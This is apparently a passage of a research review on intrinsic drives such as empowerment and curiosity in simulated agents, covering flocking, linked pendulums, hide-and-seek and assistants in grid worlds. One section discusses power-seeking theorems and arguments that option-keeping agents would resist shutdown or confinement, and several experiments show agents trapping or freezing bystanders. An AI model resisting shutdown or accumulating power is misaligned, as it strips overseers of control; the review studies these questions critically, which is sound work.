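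The evidence for building is weaker. Ji and colleagues show a "house" of plants and crafting tables that an agent put up early in training while enemies were present. This picture and the one of the agent making tools come from one training run. They also show placed objects from the other four runs, but they selected these examples and don't report how often an agent enclosed itself. Placing a table uses up wood, and this change to the inventory gives the agent a reason to place tables whether or not they keep enemies out.

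Ji and colleagues also trained an agent that earned one point for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. They give no figures for this comparison, though the result is plausible. It suggests that a reward for staying alive isn't enough to explain the crafting, but this agent is a weak baseline for collecting items because it wasn't rewarded for the items it held.

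A task reward can lead to building too. Hafner trained an agent called DreamerV2 for 50 million steps with the game's points as its reward. It learned to bridge lakes and to grow and defend plants. It also learned to dig caves at night and close the entrances with stones, although the game gives no points for shelter.

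## Cooperation and domination between agents with the same drive

The 2013 string puzzle was designed so that pulling alone hardly worked. A better test of whether a drive favours cooperation would leave agents free to ignore or obstruct one another. In experiments closer to that, agents that each kept their own options open have formed flocks, risen together or held each other down, depending mainly on how strong they were and what they sensed.

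### Flocks without a flocking rule

In many models of flocking, each simulated bird follows rules to stay near its neighbours and match their direction. These rules reproduce a flock but don't explain why a bird would follow them.

Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, tried to derive such rules from path entropy. In their simplest example, a group of eight agents chooses between doors A and B. One door leads to four further paths and the other to only one, but nobody knows which is which. If A is the richer door, spreading the agents evenly over all five paths sends each of them through A with probability 4/5. If B is richer, the probability is 1/5. Mann and Garnett average the two cases:

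P(k agents choose A) = ½ C(8,k) (4ᵏ + 4⁸⁻ᵏ) / 5⁸

where C(8,k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of eight. All eight then go through the same door 17% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each tossed its own coin.

A more general version of the model, with a random number of futures behind each door, gives a rule for how each individual chooses. If *a* agents have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, the next agent chooses A with probability (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2). After three choices of A and one of B, the probability is 4/6. Some studies of insects, fish and people have found similar proportional responses, but others have found that animals follow a majority more strongly.

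The averaging step is doubtful. Mann and Garnett present their distribution as the one with the highest path entropy averaged over the two cases, but in the eight-agent example it gives about 10.2 nats, while independent coin tosses give 11.1. Coin tosses make the choice of doors more varied and, on average, leave just as many paths behind the doors. The agents could cluster behind the richer door only if they had information about which one it was. Mann and Garnett also see no clear reason for individuals to want more entropy, and treat the principle as a statement about an observer's uncertainty. Their model is therefore weak evidence for a drive, and they only sketched how it might apply to moving groups.

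Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, gave the drive to each individual in a simulated flock. Each agent is a disc on an endless plane. At every step it can go straight at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. It sees the others through a ring of 40 sensors, each registering 1 if other discs fill more than half of its field of view and 0 otherwise.

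To choose a move, the agent looks four steps ahead, assuming all the others keep moving in a straight line. Each of its five possible moves opens a branch of up to 156 future positions. The agent calculates what it would see from each position, counts the distinct views on each branch, and takes the move whose branch has the most.

Groups of 50 formed a tight flock with an alignment of about 0.98, where 1 means all agents head in the same direction. This is within 1% of a typical value for starlings. The model's dimensions suggest why alignment is useful. A lone neighbour is too small to trigger a sensor beyond about 25 disc radii, and two agents flying in opposite directions at normal speed separate by 20 radii per step. An agent that leaves the others soon sees nothing, and its view then stays the same as it moves.

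The flock depended on several choices in the set-up. The shorter the horizon, the more often agents drifted away. Too many sensors made every view unique, and too few made views too coarse. The agents also had to start fairly close together and facing roughly the same way, or they broke up into smaller flocks. Collisions fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Charlesworth and Turner describe collision avoidance as emerging without being built in, but a branch ended wherever the agent expected a collision, so a collision worked much like an absorbing state.

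Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, replaced the count with the entropy of the views along each branch. Kappen's objection doesn't apply, because this entropy measures how varied the views are, not how probable the paths are. Fast agents with moderate turning again formed aligned flocks. Other speeds and turning angles produced disordered or rotating groups, which Turner compares to groups of insects and fish. A little random error in the agents' predictions of one another made the flock more orderly, probably because real neighbours don't fly in straight lines either.

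These results make it plausible that keeping options open leads to flocking, but other drives may produce it too. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* reports that artificial fish learned to group under all four of the intrinsic drives tested, at least as strongly as real adult fish by one measure. Calling the flocks cooperative would also overstate the result, because the agents stay together for the more varied view that neighbours provide, and none of them gives anything up for another.

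### Treating other agents as noise

In their 2026 work on groups, Shah and colleagues extended the weak-push calculation of empowerment to several agents. Each agent counts the effects of the others' pushes as noise. For two agents, with a single push each and a single measured angle, the empowerment of agent 1 becomes

E₁ = ½ ln(1 + g₁₁P₁ / (R + g₁₂P₂))

P₁ and P₂ are the powers of the two agents' pushes, and R is the noise in agent 1's sensor. The gain g₁₁ measures how strongly agent 1's push affects its own angle, and g₁₂ measures how strongly agent 2's push affects the same angle. If g₁₁P₁ is 3 and R is 1, agent 1 has 0.69 nats of empowerment when alone. Adding agent 2 with g₁₂P₂ = 2 halves this to 0.35 nats.

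An agent can usually influence its future in several ways, such as pushing early or late, and the best way to divide its power among them depends on how the other agents divide theirs. Shah and colleagues compute these divisions by repeating the water-filling procedure for each agent in turn.

Suppose two identical agents each have 2 units of power to divide between two ways of influencing their own futures. Background noise is 1 for the first way and 2 for the second, and half the power an agent puts into each way adds to the other agent's noise there. If agent B uses no power at first, agent A's best split is 1.5 to 0.5. B's best reply is 1.25 to 0.75, A then moves to 1.375 to 0.625, and both eventually settle at about 1.33 to 0.67. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can gain by changing only its own split.

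The equilibrium determines only how each agent measures its influence. Each agent moves by applying the push that raises its own empowerment fastest, calculated as if the others did nothing, so the agents' movements need not be best replies to one another. The agents have the correct equations of motion and learn nothing.

### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

In the smaller of their two experiments, Shah and colleagues joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent had a motor at its own hinge, sensed only its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. The researchers varied each motor's maximum torque and recorded which pendulums ended up within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical.

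When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to rise and stay up while the tendon held the weaker one down. When the motors had similar strength, the pendulums could rise together. With less than about 0.5 units of torque, neither agent raised its pendulum under its own drive.

The agents all had the same drive, so their relative strength determined whether one dominated or both cooperated. Both agents had high empowerment when they rose together, but generally less than a dominant agent had in a very unequal pair. Their cooperation looks more like a balance of power than a preference for helping, and giving one agent a stronger motor could end it.

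When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left pendulum rose over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it could never have risen by itself. The stronger the helper, the weaker the agent it could raise. In the fence experiment, by contrast, the agent freed its pet only because the pet's random movements added to the agent's own score.

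### A flock that splits in two

The larger experiment used 125 agents that moved at constant speed around a space whose opposite edges connect. The simulated physics already pulled each agent's heading towards its neighbours' headings, as in a standard flocking model by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues. Each agent could also steer and sensed only its own heading.

Without the drive, the agents soon all flew the same way and their average empowerment fell steadily. With it, they split into two streams flying in opposite directions, and their empowerment stayed much higher. Overall alignment stayed near zero because the two streams cancelled each other out.

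The drive works against consensus here because if one agent in a unanimous flock turns, the others pull it back into line. This pull probably acts on an agent's heading much as gravity acts on a pendulum. An agent flying with its neighbours is like a hanging pendulum, and one flying against them is like an upright one, because after any slight turn the neighbours pull it further round. This explains the behaviour of agents along the border between the streams better than that of agents in the middle of a stream, whose neighbours mostly share their heading.

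The same explanation fits another run, in which Shah and colleagues chose one of 100 agents as a leader and had the other 99 maximise its empowerment. The 99 lined up with one another, and the leader flew against them. The 99 gave up their own freedom to turn, and the leader's empowerment increased.

The 2019 flocks and the 2026 streams came from similar drives but differed in two ways:

| | Charlesworth and Turner | Shah and colleagues |
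|---|---|---|
| What the agent senses | Its view of the others | Its own heading |
| Effect of neighbours on the score | They make views more varied | They interfere with steering |
| Alignment in the physics | None | Built in |
| Result | One aligned flock | Two opposing streams |

Shah and colleagues emphasise the choice of sensor. The sensor clearly matters, but the physics also changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. An agent in the 2019 world that sensed only its own heading would have gained almost nothing by flying with or against the others, because nothing in that world resisted a turn.

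### Rewards for influencing others

Another way to get cooperation is to put the other agents into the reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. At each step, agent k considers the other actions it could have taken and how agent j would have responded to each. Its influence reward is

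c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ]

Here aₖ and aⱼ are the actions of agents k and j, and s is the situation. D measures how much j's action probabilities, given what k actually did, differ from j's average action probabilities over everything k might have done.

Suppose one agent moves half the time and otherwise stands still. A second agent goes north nine times in ten when the first one moves, and one time in ten when it stands still. The first agent earns 0.53 bits at each step, the same as the mutual information for the switch that does the opposite one time in ten. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. It depends on the influence an agent actually has, while empowerment depends on the most influence it could have.

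Jaques and colleagues tested this in two apple-collecting games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which selfish play benefits individuals at first but leaves everyone worse off. Agents rewarded for both apples and influence collected more as a group than agents rewarded for apples alone. In one Cleanup run, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when going after an apple, so other agents could learn from its movements about apples they couldn't see.

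In another experiment, agents could send each other symbols. In Cleanup, the messages worked best when the part of the network that chose them was trained on influence alone, with no reward for apples. This is the closest the study came to a drive without a task reward, but the part that chose movements was still rewarded only for apples. Influence probably led to useful messages because a listener rewarded only for apples will ignore a symbol unless it helps to find them. Agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

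Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence another in uncooperative ways, such as by blocking its path. They also expect agents to send honest messages only when they meet repeatedly, because a liar would then lose its influence.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used a hide-and-seek reward, not an intrinsic drive, in its main experiment. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Each hider earned 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward, and neither side was rewarded for touching objects. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored.

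The two teams went through six strategies, each a response to the one before:

1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built forts from boxes and locked them in place.
3. Some 75 million games later, the seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. After another 10 million, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them.
5. By 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort.
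6. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

Hiders also divided up the work, often fetching separate boxes for a fort. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. This cooperation is less surprising than the tool use, because the shared reward directly penalised a hider whenever a teammate was seen.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents on a bonus for rarely visited states. When the bonus covered only the positions of the boxes, a single agent moved them a lot. When it covered more variables, up to everything that one to three agents observed, the agents moved the boxes much less. Random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar observations, did only slightly better with the full observations.

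This is good evidence that competition can keep producing new problems after an agent has solved the old ones. It is weaker evidence against intrinsic drives in general, since both comparison drives sought novelty and the main measure was how far agents and boxes moved. The skills also transferred poorly. On three of five new tasks, agents trained in hide-and-seek did slightly better than both novelty-trained agents and agents with no prior training. On a task of building a shelter around an object, which sounds like building a fort, they learned a little more slowly than agents with no prior training.

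### Keeping options open and seeking power

An agent that keeps its options open has a reason to resist anything that closes them, including people who want to confine it or switch it off. Wissner-Gross suggested to Gizmodo in 2013 that his theory predicts AI systems may be fundamentally opposed to being boxed in. Kappen's analysis undermines the claim that the published equations predict this. The prediction is more reasonable for an empowerment-driven agent, provided its sensed variables and horizon extend beyond the box.

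A better-known argument concerns agents with ordinary goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that keeping options open is the best strategy for most reward functions in certain worlds. (The lead author is Alexander Turner, not the physicist who studied flocks.) They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

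The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. V*(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the discount.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end can expect ½ per step. If it can choose between two places to stay, it takes the better one and can expect ⅔, and with n places it can expect n/(n + 1).

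| Places where the agent could stay | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 6.64 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 7.64 |

An agent driven by empowerment gains as much when its options increase from 100 to 200 as when they increase from one to two, whereas an agent with an ordinary goal gains almost nothing from the extra 100.

Because POWER depends on which rewards are likely, the theorem counts rearrangements of a reward function. Suppose an agent can stay forever in one of three states, including shutdown, and the states are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown is the best choice in two of the six possible orders. More generally, if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek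 Power* (2022) shows that this tendency gets stronger as the number of options grows. In a toy world with four states to stay in, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements.

The result for shutdown rests on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy and cares about its average reward over the very long run.
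- Rewards depend only on the state, and every rearrangement of them counts equally.
- Shutdown is a single state with no exit, and the agent has other states where it could stay.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents in real tasks often see only part of the world, that trained agents are rarely optimal, and that designers don't pick rewards at random. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

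Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step of counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there, so adding it would be an easy way to make agents safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that gives up the counting argument, which treats every state as a separate option. The occupancy agents had a similar weakness, since giving them four useless actions after death was enough to remove their preference for staying alive.

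Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about what that agent will do, because it acts on the values it has, and that wanting to avoid shutdown is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may predict little unless we know something about the agent's goals, though it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

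Thorstad's objections to using the theorem as a forecast for AI systems in general seem strong. They are less reassuring about a system built to maximise its own empowerment, because we already know that its goal is to keep its options open. Shutdown would directly reduce its empowerment. Such a system needn't be dangerous if it has little power, a short horizon or a narrow set of sensed variables. But the linked pendulums show on a very small scale that a strong agent can hold down a weaker one as a side effect of keeping its own options open.

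### Empowering people instead

One proposed remedy is to have machines maximise people's empowerment. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested empowerment in 2017 as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The idea is attractive because a machine could help someone reach more outcomes without having to work out which one they want, as the helpful pendulum did for its neighbour.

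Most research on such assistants involves one machine and one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. In five-by-five grids with walls and boxes, a user and a bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, while a learning assistant moves the boxes. The researchers trained the assistant either to raise the user's influence over the next three steps or to help the user reach the goal it inferred. They checked whether the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

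| What the assistant can do | Bystander lost influence: trained on user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence: trained on inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowerment was clearly the safer objective for the more capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the empowerment calculation already accounted for the bystander moving at random, whereas the goal-directed assistant treated this movement as interference and froze the bystander to stop it.

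The lower percentages are hard to interpret. The definition counts any drop in the bystander's influence, so an assistant with no consistent effect might produce one in about half the layouts by chance. The individual cases are more convincing. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because moving the box did nothing for the user.

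A natural fix is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the summed objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. With more bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

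Even with a single person, the assistant could fall into the trap of the controllable toy and supply options that the person doesn't want.

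## What the designers supplied in each case

In all of these experiments, the designers chose the drive, decided what it would measure, built a world and chose a horizon. The table lists these choices for the main cases. "Learned" covers both agents that build a model of the world and agents that learn only by trial and error.

| Drive | Dynamics | Horizon | Sensed variables | Walls or deaths built in | Behaviour | Controls |
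|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path entropy (Wissner-Gross and Freer) | Known | Longer than the system's own time scale | All positions and momenta | Box walls, tube, compartments | Pole raised, disc freed, bar pulled | In the supplement |
| Empowerment, pendulum (Jung and colleagues) | Known, then learned | 0.6 seconds | Whole state | None | Pole raised | Fastest possible swing-up; agent penalised for not being upright |
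| Empowerment, weak pushes (Tiomkin and colleagues) | Known | 0.5 seconds (single pendulum) | Whole state | No deaths | Poles raised | Two related drives |
| Predictive information, armband (Martius and colleagues) | Learned | Two steps | Joint positions | Obstacles and walls | Rolling | Learning switched off; fixed connections |
| Curiosity (Burda and colleagues) | Learned | Prediction of the next observation | Features of the screen | Death returns the agent to the start | Partial success in many games | Random play; several kinds of features |
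| Surprise minimisation (Berseth and colleagues) | Learned | Rest of the run | Board cells, images or body position | Falling pieces, fireballs, a cliff | Rows cleared, fireballs dodged | Novelty-seeking agents; agent penalised for losing |
| Maximum occupancy, cart and pole (Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues) | Known | Unlimited, discounted | Own choice of actions | Death at 36 degrees and at the track's ends | Pole swings without falling | Survival reward; empowerment; active inference |
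| Maximum occupancy, hidden food (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote) | Known | Unlimited, discounted | Own choice of actions | Death at zero energy | Trips between two food sources | Empowerment; active inference |
| Empowerment, blocks (Salge and colleagues) | Known | 15 steps | Agent's location | Lava | Stairs, bridges, dams | Three bodies in one world |
| Empowerment, Craftax-Classic (Ji and colleagues) | Learned | About 20 steps | 12 inventory counts | Enemies, hunger, thirst | Tools, placed objects | Survival reward; altered versions of the method |
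| Empowerment, ant (Ji and colleagues) | Learned | About 100 steps | All 42 variables, or the ball's position | Arena walls | Walks to the centre, or kicks the ball | Two earlier empowerment methods |
| Variety of views (Charlesworth and Turner) | Known, with neighbours assumed to fly straight | Four steps | 40 on-off sensors | A collision ends a branch | One flock | Other horizons and numbers of sensors |
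| Empowerment, linked pendulums (Shah and colleagues) | Known | 1.3 seconds | Own angle | None | Both rise, or one holds the other down | A helper that maximises its neighbour's empowerment |

In eight of the 13 rows, the designers gave the agent the rules of its world, although Jung and colleagues later withheld them. None of the formulas in the first column determines the horizon or which variables the agent senses.

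### A balanced pole fits several drives

Agents have balanced a pole under empowerment, maximum occupancy, active inference and a plain reward for staying alive. If two drives each keep the pole up 95 times in 100, seeing a balanced pole doesn't help determine which drive the agent has. The same is true of seeing an agent stay alive, and of the grouping that four different drives produced in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*.

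The way an agent balances the pole is more informative, because only the occupancy agent of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues kept swinging it widely. But the empowered and active inference agents behaved alike, both with the cart and pole and in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's world of hidden food.

The pole's starting position and the rule for ending a run also matter. If a fall ends the run, any drive that favors staying alive also favors balancing. A better test starts with the pole hanging and never ends the run early, because empowerment and its close relatives then favor lifting the pole, while a survival reward and the occupancy principle do not. Raising the pole under these conditions is therefore decent evidence for empowerment or one of its relatives over the other drives, though it doesn't show which one produced the behavior.

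### Part of the specification moves to the sensors

The clearest case is the simulated ant, which walked to the middle of its arena when it was scored on one set of variables and dribbled a ball when it was scored on another. Its policies received all the variables as input in both versions, and only the score changed.

Ji and colleagues also changed the starting positions, which slightly confounds the comparison. In the version that covered all 42 variables, the ant started in a corner and the ball lay 1.5 metres beyond the centre. In the ball-only version, the ball was at the centre and the ant started 80% of the way from the corner to the ball. This must have made the ball easier to find, but it doesn't explain why the ant learned to kick it in many different directions, so the sensed variables probably account for most of the difference.

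Designers still specify less by choosing sensors than by writing a reward. A reward for putting the ball in a goal specifies where the ball should be, while measuring empowerment over the ball's position treats all positions as equally good. In Craftax-Classic, the designers picked the inventory but gave no preference for iron over wood, and the agent discovered what it could do with the inventory.

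For the occupancy principle, the designers' equivalent choice is the list of actions available to the agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say they don't address how an agent would learn which actions are available.

Shah and colleagues describe their groups as "tunable", with settings for the sensor, the power of the pushes, the horizon and whose empowerment each agent maximises, and they expect other sensors to produce quite different kinds of organisation. This is a reasonable research programme for physics, but it complicates the claim that one drive is enough, because five values for each of four settings give 625 versions of the drive. If researchers try many versions and report the lively ones, their own judgement of what looks interesting has partly taken the place of a reward.

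### Worlds with one good way to gain options

The string puzzle is the clearest example of a world built around the wanted behaviour, because pulling alone hardly worked. Wissner-Gross and Freer say they chose the tool and string puzzles because these isolate major human behavioural capabilities. Isolating an ability is also normal in animal research, where a chimpanzee in a rope test has few useful things to pull. But such an experiment can show only that an agent will take a route to more options when there is almost no other route.

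Other worlds narrow the agent's choices less obviously. A stream of lava makes a bridge valuable to any agent that counts the places it can reach, and Craftax-Classic has ready-made actions for making tools. Berseth and colleagues tested their drive in unstable worlds, which gave it unusually good conditions, and they note that most Atari games are not clearly unstable.

When the score included the ant's whole body as well as the ball, the ant gained options by moving away from the walls. Playing with the ball was no longer the main way to score, even though the ball was close by.

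The pattern isn't universal. Gravity makes an upright pendulum sensitive to small pushes without any help from a designer, although engineers chose the pendulum as a test because of that sensitivity. Salge and colleagues' block world is a better counterexample, because three bodies in the same world produced three different results. A world designed to produce stairs would have been unlikely to produce the other two results as well.

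### When the defenders' reply holds

Researchers who favour these drives can accept most of this without seeing it as an objection. They can reply that behaviour ought to depend on the body and the world, and that a drive that made a fish and a bird do the same thing would be useless. Shah and colleagues argue that engineered rewards are tied to particular tasks, hard to design and prone to produce brittle solutions, while the behaviour produced by intrinsic drives comes from the way an agent and its surroundings interact. They add that a person can combine and refine such general behaviours later.

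Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designer could reward the weight or volume of dust collected, energy efficiency, or a weighted mixture, and no choice is obviously right. Telling the robot to care about dust seems much easier than choosing among these rewards.

It is easier partly because it specifies less. A vacuum cleaner that maximised its empowerment over dust would act to increase its ability to put dust anywhere, including back on the carpet. Anyone who wants a clean floor still has to specify that goal at some point. The reply works for a robot that should become good at handling dust before anyone gives it a task, but not for one that should clean on the first day.

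The saving also depends on reuse. If one choice of sensors serves for many worlds and many later tasks, it is clearly less work than a reward for each. Tiomkin and colleagues come fairly close to this, since their method measured influence over the whole state and raised a single pendulum, a double pendulum and a pole on a cart. Ji and colleagues used one algorithm throughout but changed several settings between worlds:

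| | Ant, whole state | Ant, ball only | Gripper and cubes | Craftax-Classic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables in the drive | 42 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Numbers in each skill's label | 2 | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| Noise added for the classifier | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | None |

This is modest tuning, and most learning methods need some. But the designers chose the sensed variables separately for each world, based on what the agent should control, which leaves little advantage over writing a reward for each world.

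Something similar applies to deaths. Belikov defends energy limits on the grounds that every real environment has scarce resources. This argument holds for constraints that would exist without the experimenter. A real robot with a flat battery stops moving whether or not a programmer writes a rule about it, so an energy limit is a fair part of its world. Ending a run when a pole reaches 36 degrees is different, because a real pole can keep swinging past that angle.

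### Kiefer's unification

Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy are all forms of constrained entropy maximisation, in which an agent keeps things as varied as possible within some limit. If the three drives were one principle, the differences between them would matter less.

For empowerment, he uses the fact that the mutual information between actions A and observations O splits in two ways:

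I(A;O) = H(A) − H(A|O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

The left-hand split shows that the agent gains from varied actions as long as its observations reveal which action it took, and the right-hand split shows that it gains from varied observations as long as its actions determine them. In both cases, the agent's control over what it observes limits the gain.

One version of the free energy that an active inference agent minimises is

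F = (average expected free energy of the policies) − H(policies)

Lowering F raises the entropy of the policies, but the agent's model limits this because the first term penalises policies expected to lead to observations that are unlikely under the model. Kiefer builds on an earlier claim by Friston and others that empowerment is what remains when every policy is equally risky in this sense.

Kiefer finds that maximum occupancy, though seemingly unlimited, is limited by the division of the world into an agent with actions and everything else. That division gives the agent a reason to avoid death. He also notes that if the weight β on varied outcomes is negative, the occupancy formula comes close to empowerment, because the agent then seeks varied actions with predictable results. He grants that a negative β departs from the spirit of the principle.

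How close it comes depends on the world. Suppose an agent can choose between three rooms. The first has four buttons that do nothing. The second has one button, which brings up one of eight pictures at random. The third has two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off. The best score per step, in bits, is:

| Room | Actions only (β = 0) | Actions and outcomes (β = 1) | Varied actions, predictable outcomes (β = −1) | Empowerment |
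|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dead buttons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One button, random pictures | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Two buttons, working lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Empowerment favours the lamp, and β = 1 favours the random pictures. β = −1, which was supposed to resemble empowerment, favours the dead buttons because it counts actions as different even when their effects are the same.

The drives also add up differently over time. Belikov describes a world whose final signal depends on whether two successive actions differ. If both actions are random, neither action alone reveals anything about the signal, but the pair determines it. Two-step empowerment is therefore 1 bit, although both single-step amounts are zero. Occupancy with β = 0 gives 1 bit for each action. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note more generally that empowerment, unlike their own measure, is not a sum of separate amounts for each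 step.

A bigger problem is that the shared form, maximising entropy under a constraint, excludes little. It also fits an agent that keeps its actions as varied as possible while earning a set average number of points for keeping a pole upright. That agent's constraint is an ordinary task reward, which these drives were meant to replace. Kiefer himself says that the built-in preferences of active inference work much like a hand-written reward in practice.

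He goes further and suggests that all agents maximise occupancy on the longest timescale, because the entropy of the universe can only increase. If so, the claim is equally true of an agent that balances a pole and one that knocks it over, so it can't help predict either behaviour.

The unification is useful for sorting the drives and for locating the designer's contribution, which is mostly in the constraint. It doesn't make the drives one principle in the sense the original claim requires. Evidence that an agent maximizing empowerment raises a pendulum doesn't support claims about an agent with a different drive, such as one that prefers to press buttons that do nothing.

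### Language models

Language models look like a striking success for a single objective. In the first and longest stage of training, a model reads a huge amount of text and adjusts itself to predict each next word (or piece of a word), which means lowering

−log p(next word | the words before it)

Training on this one score produces translation, arithmetic, programming and many other abilities that nobody rewarded separately. Its formula is the same measure of surprise that Berseth and colleagues used, but with a model's prediction in place of their record of past states.

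But the Tetris agent lowers its surprise by acting on the board, while a language model at this stage of training can't act on the text and lowers its surprise only by improving its predictions. The model has no actions whose variety or influence we could measure, so neither empowerment nor occupancy applies to it.

The abilities also clearly come from the text, which records people translating, calculating and writing programs. Predicting those records well requires reproducing a good deal of what the writers did. If the same model were trained with the same objective on letters drawn uniformly at random from a 26-letter alphabet, it would learn only that all letters are equally common, and its best possible score would be log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per letter. An agent in an empty arena has no such record to copy and must find any useful behaviour by itself.

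Developers then train the models with task-specific rewards, based on people's ratings of the models' answers, on whether a solution is correct and on whether a program passes its tests. These rewards shape much of what a user of a finished model sees.

Language models are good evidence that a general objective can produce many abilities when the training data already contain examples of them, but they don't show whether a drive such as empowerment or curiosity would produce those abilities in an agent that starts without such data.

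## What would validate the claim in complex environments

The three versions of the claim, about varied behaviour, usefulness for later tasks and natural intelligence, need separate tests. Researchers have made the most progress in testing usefulness, with a theorem, several benchmarks and some discouraging results.

### Settings fixed before the first run

To test fairly whether a single drive produces varied behaviour, researchers would fix the drive, the horizon and the sensed variables, then run the same program in several different environments. If each setting of a drive has a 10% chance of producing something that looks like tool use, a researcher who tries 20 settings has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once.

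Current practice provides part of this validation. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026), which trains agents under an intrinsic drive, averages all its results over 10 seeds (training runs that differ only in their random numbers), but it lists separate settings for each environment. Researchers should also show the result for every seed, because an average can mislead. If half the seeds produce agents that balance a pole perfectly and half produce agents that never do, the average is the same as if every agent kept the pole up half the time.

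Researchers also have to measure behaviour with something other than the drive's own score, since a higher empowerment estimate sometimes went with worse behaviour in Ji and colleagues' experiments. People who don't know which agent they are watching could label video clips of behaviour that nobody predicted. That would answer the complaint that researchers named the discs "hand" and "tool" only after seeing where they went.

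Defenders of a drive could reasonably object that no single horizon suits both a pendulum and a crafting game. Researchers could then fix a rule for setting the horizon instead of fixing its length, provided they choose the rule before they see any results. For example, the rule could make the horizon twice as long as the effect of a random action usually lasts.

### A protocol for three worlds

For empowerment, such a test might use a 2-second horizon in every environment. The sensed variables would be all the positions, angles and speeds in the world, each divided by how much it varies when the agent acts at random.

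| | Balancing | Tool use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | A cart with a hanging pole and a weak motor | A ball behind bars, four sticks of which only one is long enough, and a dial with 100 settings | Two agents, some loose balls, and a second room behind a beam that takes two agents to lift |
| What ends a trial early | Nothing | Falling into a pit | Either agent falling into a pit |
| Success | Pole within 12 degrees of vertical for the last 10 of 60 seconds | Agent pulls the ball out with the long stick within 5 minutes | Both agents enter the second room within 5 minutes |

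The dial and the loose balls matter because they give the agents other ways to gain influence. In the cooperation world, the agents can also ignore each other or get in each other's way.

The researchers would compare empowerment with random action, a reward of one point per step survived, and three rival drives: curiosity, surprise minimisation and maximum occupancy. They would also train an agent on the success measure itself, using the same learning method and number of steps. Training each of the six learning agents with 20 seeds in each of the three worlds would take 360 runs.

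A seed counts as successful if the agent succeeds in at least 50 of 100 trials from new starting positions. Empowerment passes in a world if at least 15 of its 20 seeds succeed and no more than 5 succeed under random action or the survival reward. If each seed had an even chance of success, 15 or more would succeed only 2% of the time.

The claim fails for this drive and these settings if, in any one world, 5 or fewer seeds succeed with the drive while at least 15 succeed with the task reward. Without the second condition, the learning method might be too weak, or the training too short, for any agent to succeed. If 6 to 14 seeds succeed with the drive, more seeds would be needed. If a rival drive also passed in every world, a single drive would still be enough, but there would be no reason to single out empowerment.

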